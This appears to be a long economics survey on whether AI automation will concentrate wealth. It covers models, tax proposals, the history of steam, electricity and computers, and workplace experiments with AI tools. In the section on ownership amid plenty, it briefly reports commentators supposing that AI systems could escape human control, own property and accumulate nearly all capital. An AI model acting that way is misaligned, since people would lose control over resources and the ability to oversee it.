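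Under full automation, if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a high level, perhaps a Gini of 0.95, compared with the highest income Gini on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. But the rich have historically saved more than the poor, and Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the best returns. Falling returns would no longer limit how much these differences increase inequality.

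Small investors would also miss some of the best investments. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Much of an AI company's value lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess, so ordinary investors will pay less for its shares than a large fund whose experts can examine it. If wealth became very concentrated, companies would have even less reason to go public, since small investors would have little money to offer. Trammell and Patel accept that AI might help by making private firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

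Today, founders who start with little sometimes overtake the heirs of earlier founders. If AI systems founded companies instead, the owners of those systems would receive the gains. Heirs could still spend a family's fortune, but trusts can already prevent that. In terms of Moll and colleagues' model, Trammell and Patel expect p to fall. If γ stayed at 2.4% while p fell from 4.5% to 3%, the richest tenth of any wealthy group would own 63% of its wealth instead of 34%.

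The same argument applies to countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods made their underused workers much more productive. When machines no longer need workers, a country with a tenth of another's capital per person will have about a tenth of its income and will stay there. Minerals and land would prevent this in few countries, because natural resources earn only about 5% of world income and foreigners own much of the natural wealth in poor countries, including about half in South Africa. On this argument, poor countries could still get richer in absolute terms, but their incomes would stop catching up with those of rich countries.

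Wossnig simulates a related problem for countries that import AI. In his model, the foreign owner of the AI collects a licence fee worth about an eighth of the country's output and uses it to buy local assets, until foreigners own about 70% of the capital stock. If the owner's pricing power grows as the technology becomes essential, the fee could double and foreigners could own almost all of it. The model is framed around Britain, so the problem isn't limited to poor countries.

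### A two-point gap over a century

Suppose the wealthiest tenth own 70% of a country's capital and their wealth grows by 6% a year, while everyone else's grows by 4%. The ratio between the two groups' wealth starts at 70 to 30 and rises by a factor of 1.06/1.04 each year. The table still assumes that the wealthiest tenth earn 30% of wages.

| | At the start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
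| The group's share of capital | 70% | 86% | 94% |
| Its share of income if capital earns a third | 43% | 49% | 51% |
| Its share of income if capital earns 60% | 54% | 63% | 68% |
| Its share of income if capital earns everything | 70% | 86% | 94% |

If the government spent the money on services, a yearly tax of about 1.9% on the group's wealth would slow the growth of that wealth to 4% and hold the group's share of capital at 70% indefinitely. If the government instead gave the money to everyone else as capital, and they kept it invested, the wealthy group's share would fall to 42% after 50 years and 30% after 100.

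When nearly all income comes from capital, wealth grows at the rate of return multiplied by the fraction of income saved. A two-point gap in growth could mean that everyone earns 8%, but the wealthy group saves three quarters of its income and the other group saves half. If AI raised the return to 40% and saving habits stayed the same, their wealth would grow at 30% and 20%, and the wealthy group would own 99% of the capital after 50 years. Rapid growth makes everyone richer in this example, but it also concentrates capital much sooner.

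The calculation requires the same group to keep its advantage for generations, and the evidence on that is mixed. Moll and colleagues cite an estimate that luck explains 74% of the differences in people's returns, which leaves about a quarter for lasting differences between people. Luck also concentrates wealth, since some investors will be lucky for many years, but it doesn't keep the wealth in the same families.

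### Obsolescence and competition

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's share of income can rise without approaching 100%. People save only if the return compensates them for waiting, which he puts at 3–5% a year, and for the depreciation of the machines their savings buy. If next year's AI hardware is much better, this year's might lose 30% of its value. A new machine would then have to earn about 33% a year, however many machines already existed. If the return fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital earning 60% or 80% of income.

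This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme outcome, and Trammell and Patel themselves cite the 30% figure for AI chips. It is a weaker reason to expect inequality to stay near its present level. In the example above, if capital's share of income stops at 60%, the wealthiest tenth's share of income rises from 43% to 54%, even with no change in their share of the capital.

Obsolescence might also break up old fortunes, as it does in Moll and colleagues' model. But it would spread wealth only if the rich failed to own the replacements. An investor who owns one robot company could lose everything when a newcomer builds a better robot, while one who owns a little of every robot company, including the private newcomers, would lose much less.

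In *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, Robert Atkinson argues that competition would limit how much AI companies gain. He imagines AI raising US output from $27 trillion to $100 trillion and finds it absurd that three or four AI companies would keep the whole increase. Carmakers, hotels and insurers would still exist, he argues, and they would buy AI from companies competing for their business.

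He is probably right about the AI companies, but the owners of other businesses, such as carmakers and hotels, would earn income from capital too. If capital earned 70% of a $100 trillion economy, the owners of all businesses together would receive $70 trillion, even if no company had a monopoly. Trammell and Patel don't rely on monopoly either. They expect most of the profit to go to owners outside the AI industry, just as most of the gains from railways went to people who shipped goods.

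Atkinson's other arguments are about wages. He thinks robots won't replace nurses, plumbers or kindergarten teachers, which would keep capital's share of income well below 100%. He also argues that eliminating half of all lawyers' and consultants' jobs would reduce inequality, because their clients earn less than they do and would pay lower fees. That is a fair point about pay, but he also says fund managers and sports stars drive inequality much more than well-paid professionals do, and cheaper legal advice wouldn't reduce a fund manager's fortune.

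### Whether ownership would matter amid plenty

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if robots could meet every material desire. The investor Garry Tan replied to Patel that open markets work better than redistribution. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers that falling prices don't help a person with no wages and no capital, who can't buy bread at any price above zero, and that making bread will always take some land and energy.

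However, Mowshowitz agrees with Ben Thompson that inequality wouldn't be so bad in itself. In such a rich economy, a tiny tax would give everyone a standard of living we can hardly imagine, and he would gladly accept that even if other people owned galaxies. He worries that wealth buys political power, which the owners of capital could use to repeal the tax. On this view, people with no capital would need a secure claim on some income much more than an equal share.

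Ben Thompson also expects people to keep paying for human work. But in podcasting, one of his examples, one person can reach millions of listeners at almost no extra cost, so a few stars earn far more than everyone else. Demand for human work could keep labour's share of income high without making wages equal.

His doubt about property is harder to answer. He finds it odd that AI could become so capable and yet remain under human control and the property laws of 2025. Mowshowitz goes further. He says the essay assumes that people survive, keep owning most of the capital, and invest sensibly although machines think better than they do, and that the law respects property claims of any size. He says the conclusion obviously follows from these assumptions, but he thinks AI systems that could own property would earn the best returns and eventually hold nearly everything.

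*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes the case where AI systems accumulate capital for themselves. Inequality among people may then fall back after an initial rise, because most of the income from capital no longer goes to any person. A low Gini coefficient would not make up for that loss. Doubts about property rights weaken the case that today's wealthy families will own most future capital, but they are not a reason to expect a more equal future.

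### Taxes, funds and shares as inputs

The simplest way to put policy into these models is a flat tax at rate t on all income, which the government pays out in equal amounts to everyone. If people don't change their behaviour:

Gini after tax = (1 − t) × Gini before tax

If full automation raised the income Gini to 0.75, a tax of 44% would bring it back to 0.42. If the Gini reached 0.95, the tax would have to be 56%. These rates are high but not outlandish, since some countries already collect more than 40% of national income in tax.

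But people respond to taxes, and Albrecht argues that workers would pay for a tax on capital. If savers insist on 5% after tax, a 20% tax means that capital must earn 6.25% before tax, so firms use fewer machines and each worker produces less. In an economy where capital earns a third of income, the elasticity of substitution is 1 and machines don't wear out, the capital stock ends up 28% smaller and wages fall by 11%. Workers lose wages worth 7% of the original output, while the tax raises only 6%, so they would be slightly worse off even if they received all the revenue.

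This is a strong objection to taxing capital heavily while most people still live on wages. It assumes that savers won't accept a return below 5%. In Moll and colleagues' model, savers accept somewhat less, so owners bear part of the tax. Under full automation, there are few wages left to lose, and the harm is slower growth instead. Suppose capital earns 10% a year and its owners reinvest everything. It grows 117-fold in 50 years without a tax, but only 47-fold if the government taxes away a fifth of the income and people spend the proceeds. People without capital are still better off with the tax, because otherwise they get nothing.

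Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prefer to tax consumption at first. With a 25% tax on purchases, $100 buys $80 worth of goods today. If the owner invests it at 10%, it buys $88 worth next year, so the return on saving is still 10%. A 25% tax on income from capital would cut that return to 7.5%. They also distinguish normal returns, the minimum investors need to invest, from rents, which are anything above that. A government can tax rents without discouraging investment if it can identify them. That is difficult because a very high profit may be a reward for taking a risk that ruined other investors.

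A consumption tax equalises what people can buy but does not change who owns capital. In a note added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax with equal payments would be efficient in a simple automated economy, but say capital would still end up completely concentrated if large investors earned higher returns. Korinek and Lockwood think the tax would fail if AI systems came to use most resources for purposes other than human consumption, in which case governments would have to tax AI capital directly, at a yearly rate equal to the rate at which people discount the future, or around 4%.

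The other main approach is to give people capital instead of money. Growiec and colleagues find that a capital tax with a basic income can equalise incomes as well as "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a share of capital that they may not sell, but only universal basic capital makes ownership more equal. A tax on tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for, does worst in the long run. Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to become so plentiful that its share of income shrinks to nothing, while the owners of chips and robots collect nearly all income.

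They assume, however, that wealth within each kind of capital stays as concentrated as it was at the start. This leaves out the compounding that is central to both Moll and colleagues' model and Trammell and Patel's essay, and it may overstate how durable one-off transfers are. Suppose a public fund owns 44% of all capital and pays out everything it earns, while private owners reinvest and grow their capital by 5% a year. After 50 years the fund owns 6%. To keep its 44%, it would have to reinvest enough to grow at the same rate, leaving less for dividends.

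In Wossnig's simulation, wealth compounds and some households persistently earn higher returns than others. Wealth taxes cut the wealth Gini from about 0.63 to about 0.15, while an income tax with a basic income barely changes it. A Gini of 0.15 is far lower than any real country's, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The simulation lets people hide wealth or move it abroad, but only to a modest extent. In countries that import AI, a tax on residents' wealth doesn't reach the foreign owner, and Wossnig finds that a levy on the AI company's local sales or on the licence fee works better.

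How soon governments could afford a basic income depends on their share of AI profits. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) presents a model in which AI must be five to six times as productive as existing automation to fund a basic income worth 11% of GDP. Raising the public share of AI profits from 15% to about 33% would halve the required productivity.

Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* gives a political reason to spread ownership early. If governments wait until the labour market collapses, the people who need a basic income will have little power to bargain for an adequate one. The proposal draws on the economist James Meade and the philosopher John Rawls, who favoured a "property-owning democracy" in which many people hold productive assets from the start.

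### Which premises carry the result

Changing the worked example one premise at a time shows roughly how much each one matters. If the wealthiest tenth began with only 10% of the capital, a lasting two-point gap would still give them 22% after 50 years and 43% after 100. If they began with 70% and there were no gap, they would keep that share, but their share of income would rise as fast as automation raised capital's share. So unequal initial ownership matters most over the next few decades, and the gap matters more over a century.

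The claim that automation would raise income inequality therefore requires only two premises, that capital's share rises and that ownership stays about as unequal as it is now. The first depends on how much work AI takes over, and the second is close to an observed fact. The claim that a few families will own approximately everything also requires full automation, a gap that lasts for generations, fortunes that rarely break up, and property law that remains in force throughout. Each of these additional conditions is possible, but none has good evidence yet.

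Both claims also assume that governments won't redistribute much more than they do now. The models take tax rates as given, so they don't predict whether voters would choose 44% or whether voters would still have a say. Some economists fear that democracy depends on workers being needed. Trammell and Patel hope that democracy could survive because many people would still be able to do great damage, for example with engineered viruses, so the owners of capital would have to share power. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, whose reply Zvi Mowshowitz endorses, objected that viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines. Kulveit added that if the threat did work, rulers would have a reason to want fewer people.

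## What earlier general-purpose technologies did to inequality

Economic models of automation depend on guesses about how fast a technology will spread and how easily it will replace people, but for older technologies we know roughly what happened. Economists call a technology general-purpose if most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving and it prompts further inventions. There are only three main examples, steam power, electricity and computers, and historians still argue about all of them.

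### Steam and the Engels' pause

In 1845, Friedrich Engels described an England that was growing richer while its workers were not. The economic historian Robert Allen calls this period the "Engels' pause". Allen (2009) compared output per worker with the real wage, which is money earnings divided by the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%. The average real wage didn't grow at all from 1800 to 1830. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%, so by 1900 wages had made up most of the earlier gap.

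Allen's explanation is that capital was scarce and couldn't easily replace labour. Much of the investment went into housing and city infrastructure, which each new urban worker needed in roughly fixed amounts. He puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2. At that value, if capital earns 25% of income and workers become 10% more productive with the same capital per worker, output per worker rises by 7%, but capital's share rises to 33% and the wage falls by 4%. If capital per worker then also grows by 10%, the wage ends up 10% above where it started.

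In Allen's account, the rise in profits eventually paid for that extra capital. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their income. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. By the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise with productivity. Allen's model also gets the timing of the pause right, which is some evidence for it because he fitted it only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860.

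The size of the pause depends on whose figures one uses. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, compares several.

| Britain, 1780–1840 | Rise |
| --- | --- |
| Output per worker, as Allen reported it | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction of Allen's sum | 39% |
| Output per worker, newer annual data | 38% |
| Real wage, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wage, Feinstein's earnings with Allen's price index | 18% |
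| Real wage, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's wage series leaves no gap to explain by 1840. But Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher wage series, and Allen replies that even Clark's series shows a pause within the period.

Crafts's more important objection concerns labour's share. We can find what a wage buys by dividing it by the prices of what workers consume, but to find how much of the country's income goes to workers, we have to use the prices of what the country produces. The two sets of prices diverged because Britain exported cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper. A weaver who spent most of his pay on bread and rent gained little from cheap cloth, but his employer got less for each piece, so the same wage took up more of the revenue. Using the prices of what the country produced, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly,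 from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Profits still rose, from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but at the expense of landowners, who were also rich, so much of this change was probably from one wealthy group to another.

Population also grew unusually fast. Crafts calculates that in earlier centuries the extra people would have cut wages by about 25%, so a small rise in wages was a good result. Crafts and Mills conclude that population shocks were largely responsible for the slow growth of wages. Allen partly agrees. The pause disappears from his model when he removes either population growth or the faster growth in productivity, so he thinks both were necessary.

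The timing also counts against steam as the explanation. According to Crafts, the steam age only began after 1830, so wages stagnated while steam engines were still fairly unimportant and grew faster once they had spread. The episode is decent evidence that living standards can lag behind output for decades, but weak evidence that a general-purpose technology shifts income from workers to owners.

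### Electricity and the Great Compression

Edison's first power stations opened in 1882, but American factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years. The economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned every machine through shafts and belts, so owners built upwards and packed machines close to the shafts. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor saved some fuel but left everything else as it was.

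The large gains came when each machine had its own electric motor. Factories could then spread over a single floor, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and a repair no longer stopped work in the whole building. These changes required new buildings and people who knew how to design them, and it made little sense to scrap an old factory that still worked. Electric motors provided less than 5% of factory power in 1899 and about half of it two decades later. David estimated that their spread accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

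Inequality didn't fall during those years. The tax data that Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez compiled show the top tenth of Americans receiving around 45% of pre-tax income from the mid-1920s until 1940. Their share then dropped to about a third during the Second World War and stayed there until the 1970s. Economists call the narrowing of pay in the 1940s the Great Compression. A technology that took 40 years to spread is an unlikely cause of a fall that took about four years, so most explanations involve other causes.

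In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz describe how the share of young Americans finishing high school rose from 9% in 1910 to about half in 1940. They argue that electrified factories and modern offices increased the demand for educated workers, which would by itself have widened pay gaps. The gaps narrowed because the supply of these workers grew even faster through schooling.

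The war and the unions also raised pay at the bottom. From 1942, employers needed permission from the National War Labor Board to raise wages, and the board favoured the low-paid. But wage gaps stayed narrow for decades after the controls ended, so the controls can't be the whole explanation. Union membership grew from about a tenth of workers in the early 1930s to around a third after the war. Henry Farber and colleagues found in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021) that mid-century unions attracted less-educated workers and raised their pay, which reduced inequality.

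Schooling and unions explain wages better than they explain fortunes. For the very top, Piketty and Saez emphasise taxation. The top US income tax rate rose from around 25% in the late 1920s to 94% in 1944, which made it much harder to rebuild the fortunes that the Depression and the war had reduced.

These changes all happened in one country within about 15 years, so nobody can separate the causes precisely. Electricity probably made the compression easier to sustain, because productive factories could afford high wages. But factories were already using electric motors in 1928, when the top tenth received nearly half of all income.

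### Computers, skills and routine work

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David wrote his history of the electric motor partly in response. US productivity growth did pick up for about a decade from the mid-1990s.

American pay grew more unequal in the decades before 2008. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor report in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011) that the average college graduate earned 97% more than the average high-school graduate in 2008, about twice the gap around 1980. A simple explanation is that computers make educated people more productive, so employers compete for them.

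That doesn't explain why some badly paid jobs did well. Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane offered a better explanation in 2003. Computers follow explicit rules, so they can replace people at routine work, such as bookkeeping, typing and repetitive assembly. Computers at the time couldn't manage a team or clean a hotel room. Routine jobs were mostly in the middle of the pay scale. Acemoglu and Autor count sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs as the middle, and find that these jobs fell from 57% of US employment in 1979 to 46% in 2009. Employment grew at both ends, and many people who would once have had office or factory jobs went into low-paid services.

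Economists disagree about how much of the rise in inequality computers caused. Alan Krueger found in 1993 that people who used a computer at work earned 10–15% more than similar people who didn't. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke then found premiums of a similar size in Germany for people who used a pencil. Pencils weren't the reason these people earned more, so part of the computer premium probably came from the kind of person who gets a desk job. David Card and DiNardo pointed out that US wage inequality rose fastest in the early 1980s, when few workers had a computer and inflation was eroding the minimum wage.

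Later evidence gives the technological explanation more support. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attribute 50–70% of the change in the US wage structure since 1980 to the falling relative pay of workers who did routine tasks in industries that were automating them. Their measure of automation includes industrial robots and other machinery as well as software.

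The share of pre-tax income going to the richest 1% roughly doubled in the United States after 1980 but rose by only a few percentage points in France, although offices in both countries bought the same computers. Tax, pay-setting and the growth of finance are more promising explanations for that difference than computers.

Some economists see a second Engels' pause in this period. *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (Conversable Economist, 2019) notes that rapid technical progress, stagnant typical wages and soaring profits describe recent US history fairly well. Lichtenberg reports that Allen himself dates the start of a new pause in the United States and Britain to the early 1970s. If Allen is right, personal computers can't have started it, because almost no offices had them until the 1980s.

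### How technologies reach poorer countries

The three cases are about inequality within rich countries. There is much more evidence on inequality between countries, because economists can track the spread of many technologies across many countries.

Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. They estimate that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person.

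They measure the delay by comparing growth curves. Use of a new technology typically grows quickly at first and then slows down. If the curve for tractors in one country looks like the American curve moved 30 years to the right, tractors arrived there about 30 years later. This method doesn't require a record of the first tractor. A curve can also be lower without being later, which means the country uses the technology less intensively.

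Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured how long 25 technologies took to arrive in 139 countries and how widely they were then used. They found that delays in arrival have become much shorter, especially in poor countries. Mechanical spindles, invented in 1779, took an average of 130 years to arrive, cars took 36, cellphones 14 and the internet 6.

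But the gap in use has grown. On average, non-Western countries use a technology about 47% as intensively as Western countries do. The figure is about 83% for spindles, 27% for cars and 47% for the internet. These figures already account for poorer countries buying less of everything, so they measure an additional gap. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain this gap, but they mention possible causes, such as a lack of roads or credit, or interest groups that block a technology.

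Comin and Mestieri put the delays in technology's arrival and the gaps in how intensively countries used it into a model of economic growth. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. The model reproduces about 75% of this widening, compared with 80% in a 2013 version. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the divergence in the twentieth.

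The 75% is an accounting result, so it doesn't show that sending more machines would have closed three quarters of the gap. Whatever kept tractors out of a country, such as bad government, may have kept it poor in other ways too. The estimates also leave out about a third of the country-technology pairs because the curves gave implausible or imprecise results.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), written for the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO. They confirm that use diverged for technologies invented before 1990. For three later technologies, 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, they find convergence, with developing economies at 110%, 98% and 135% of the advanced countries' level. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* presents this as a dramatic reversal.

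This probably overstates the change. Fink and colleagues measure those three by how many people live within range of a network, whether or not they use it. Their cellphone estimate, which comes from the older data, puts developing economies at only 43% of the advanced level. Network coverage is much easier to extend than the money and skills people need to use it.

### Mobile phones

The mobile phone is the best example of a technology that reached poor people quickly. Comin (2016) notes that it arrived in rich and poor countries only a few years apart. It didn't need wires to each house, a village could share one handset, and prepaid credit suited people without bank accounts.

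*Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, puts ownership at 82% of people aged ten and over worldwide and 53% in low-income countries. Phones have also helped some poor people financially. Kenya's M-Pesa service lets people send money by text message, and the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that it had lifted about 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty.

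In Africa, 66% of people own a mobile phone, but only 36% are online. WIPO reports that in 2023, 12% of Africans had access to 5G, the newest kind of mobile network, compared with 74% of Europeans. If AI follows the same path, nearly everyone may soon have some version of it, but the versions that can run a business may stay concentrated in rich countries.

Wide access also didn't prevent large fortunes. *Forbes* ranked Carlos Slim, whose companies dominated the Mexican telephone market, as the richest person in the world from 2010 to 2013. He became so rich because tens of millions of people, many of them poor, bought his companies' services. A 2012 OECD review estimated that weak competition in Mexican telecommunications had cost the economy 1.8% of GDP a year. With stronger competition, Mexicans could still have had phones, and Slim's fortune would have been smaller.

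### How much innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated the profits that US firms earned from innovation beyond a normal return on their capital, and compared them with the total value of the innovations to society. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, innovators in the postwar period kept about 2.2% of that value.

The figure is so low because innovators capture only about 7% of the value at the start, and that share shrinks by about a fifth each year as rivals copy them. If an invention is worth $1 million a year to society, the innovator gets $70,000 in the first year, $56,000 in the second and $45,000 in the third. After 15 years, the innovator has received about $340,000 of the $15 million total.

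Nordhaus used this to criticise the technology boom of the late 1990s. He calculated that the $6 trillion rise in the value of "new economy" firms between 1995 and 2000 would make sense if the firms could keep 90% of the value they created. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) is named after the mistake of expecting to keep so much. An alchemist who learns to make gold may expect to become endlessly rich, but the price falls if he makes a lot of it or other people learn how.

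This is the best historical evidence for the view that AI's benefits will mostly go to its users. But it is compatible with enormous fortunes, because 2.2% of a very large sum can still make a small group of people very rich. If an innovation were worth $10 trillion to the United States, innovators would keep $220 billion, or $220 million each if 1,000 founders and investors shared it equally. The other $9.78 trillion, spread over 340 million people, would come to about $29,000 each.

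The public would not necessarily share the 97.8% equally. It goes to everyone except the innovators, including the shareholders of a retailer that uses someone else's software to cut its costs and keeps its prices unchanged.

The 2.2% is also an average over half a century and thousands of products. A firm with little competition can keep more for longer, and whether AI companies will face little competition depends on how similar their models remain.

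### Does the pattern apply to AI?

People often argue that every earlier technology eventually raised wages, so AI will too. This is some evidence, but three cases can't support much confidence. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much. Someone who begins with no opinion and then sees *n* successes in *n* trials should put the chance of another at:

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

With three successes this is 80%, which leaves a one in five chance that the next technology is different. The rule also assumes that the trials are alike, but Britain in 1800 had no income support beyond the poor law and gave few working men a vote, while the United States in 1945 had strong unions and very high taxes.

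The most important difference may be that AI could also do the jobs that displaced workers would move into. People who left farms found work in factories and offices because farm machines couldn't do that work, but companies are trying to build AI that can learn any kind of work.

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. The number of horses grew along with the railways, since goods still had to get to and from the station. A horse owner in 1890 could have pointed out that decades of steam power had only increased demand for his animals. Then cars, lorries and tractors could do nearly everything a horse could, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

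People have advantages that horses lacked. They can learn new trades, own shares and vote, and the economy exists to meet their wants as customers. These are good reasons to expect people to fare better than horses did, but owning shares and voting protect people's incomes without protecting their wages.

Allen's explanation of the Engels' pause points to the same problem. In his account, wages recovered because the new capital needed workers. Under full automation, capital wouldn't need workers, so wage stagnation would have no obvious end.

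The most developed case for treating AI like its predecessors is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Before a hospital can let a model that does well on medical exams prescribe drugs, somebody has to test it on patients, settle who is liable for its mistakes and redesign the staff's work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite David's factories as a precedent and expect AI's economic effects to take decades. They also expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

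There are two good objections. The first is that AI may need much less reorganisation than the electric motor did, because it can use the same computers and documents as the person it replaces and can help redesign the work. WIPO contrasts the telegraph and the car, which took around four decades to spread, with ChatGPT, which had users in virtually every country within days. But this compares how quickly they arrived, and the history of diffusion suggests that intensive use comes much later. The second objection is that supervising AI is itself a task, which will provide jobs only while people do it better than another AI system would.

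The essay's argument is about how fast organisations change, so evidence that large, regulated employers had rebuilt themselves around AI within a few years would refute it, but the rapid improvement in AI's abilities since it appeared does not.

Narayanan and Kapoor list rising inequality and the concentration of power among the risks that deserve more attention if AI is a normal technology. Their concern is consistent with the history of earlier technologies, since incomes in the United States became more equal in the decades after electrification but less equal in the decades after computers.

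| What happened before | AI would be similar if |
| --- | --- |
| People moved to work that the machines couldn't do | People remain better or cheaper than AI at enough work that customers will pay for |
| Additional capital eventually raised wages | More computing power creates more demand for human work |
| Firms took decades to reorganise | Safety rules, liability and habit slow AI down about as much |
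| Rivals copied innovators and prices fell | Several companies keep selling models of similar quality |

Some of these conditions can hold while others fail. For instance, several companies could compete to sell AI that does all work, or one company could control an AI that spreads slowly and does not affect most jobs.

Even if all four conditions hold, the adjustment could last longer than many working lives. In Allen's figures, someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 45 before the average wage began to rise.

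## Experiments on which workers gain from AI tools

In the first experiments with chatbots, weaker workers gained most. Economists had reason to expect AI to widen the pay gap between more and less educated Americans, as computers had.

In a randomised trial, researchers give the tool to randomly chosen workers. Workers with and without the tool are otherwise alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the tool. When a firm introduces a tool in stages, researchers can instead compare workers who have it with those still waiting. This evidence is slightly weaker because managers may give the tool to their best workers first.

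### The levelling effect

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals, such as marketers, grant writers and managers, for *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Each did two short writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email, and half could use ChatGPT for the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

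ChatGPT cut the average time on the task by 40% and raised quality by 18%. People with low grades on the first task improved by one or two points on a seven-point scale, while people with high grades kept them, and both groups saved about ten minutes. The correlation between a person's two grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, so among people who used ChatGPT, those who had done well on the first task had little advantage on the second.

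A third of the people offered ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer unedited, and most of the others made only small changes. Their grades were no higher than those the researchers obtained for raw ChatGPT answers. The gap in grades narrowed largely because ChatGPT was now writing most people's answers.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small American businesses' software questions by chat. Over the autumn and winter of 2020–21, their employer gave some of them an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies. These agents resolved 15% more problems per hour. The weakest fifth resolved 36% more, while the strongest fifth showed no significant change in output and a small decline in quality.

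The developers trained the assistant on past chats and gave extra weight to those of the best agents, so it probably passed their habits on to everyone else. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Some of the improvement was learning, because agents who had used the assistant for a few months still worked faster during outages than they had before they got it.

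When researchers sort workers by past results, the workers tend to drift back towards the average with or without AI tools, because some were just lucky or unlucky. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this and found that output had kept rising at every skill level, which luck alone wouldn't explain.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger, randomised test that the Chinese retailer Alibaba ran in early 2024 on 5,940 customer-service agents with less than a year in the job. Access to an AI assistant raised the average customer rating by only 0.04 on a five-point scale, but it raised the weakest fifth's ratings by 0.81 and lowered the strongest fifth's by 0.28. These group effects seem too large to produce such a small average unless the groups were weighted very unequally, so their direction is more trustworthy than their size.

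The strongest agents may have done worse because they handled several chats at once. When they used the assistant, they spent longer away from each customer, and more customers came back within ten minutes. The weaker agents received better ratings, but their customers were just as likely as before to return with the same problem.

These studies compare colleagues, who are already fairly similar because employers selected them. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) instead recruited 1,174 Argentinians aged 25 to 45 with very different amounts of schooling for *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* Participants read an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, studied the evidence and wrote back with a diagnosis and a solution. Some had an AI assistant based on GPT-4.1.

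Without AI, the better educated group's emails scored 0.55 standard deviations higher, so its average member beat roughly 70% of the other group. With AI, the gap was 0.14. Everyone then answered questions about the problem without help, and AI had narrowed this gap in understanding less. Less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than those who hadn't, but they were still 0.20 standard deviations behind better educated people who had also used it.

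### When stronger workers gain more

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, describe a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, in which a random group got access to a business adviser built on GPT-4. According to the published version, the adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The estimate for the stronger owners is uncertain, but the difference between the groups is clearer.

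The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. An adviser might tell a café owner to advertise, cut prices or open earlier. All three sound reasonable, and she needs to know her customers and her costs to tell which would lose money. A support agent's choice is much easier, because the assistant suggests one reply to one question and the customer soon reacts.

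Cruces and colleagues cite a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in which AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger consultants on tasks it could do well. Quality rose by about 43% for the weaker half and 17% for the stronger half. The trial also included a task that AI did badly, and *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), a guide to this research, reports that consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right.

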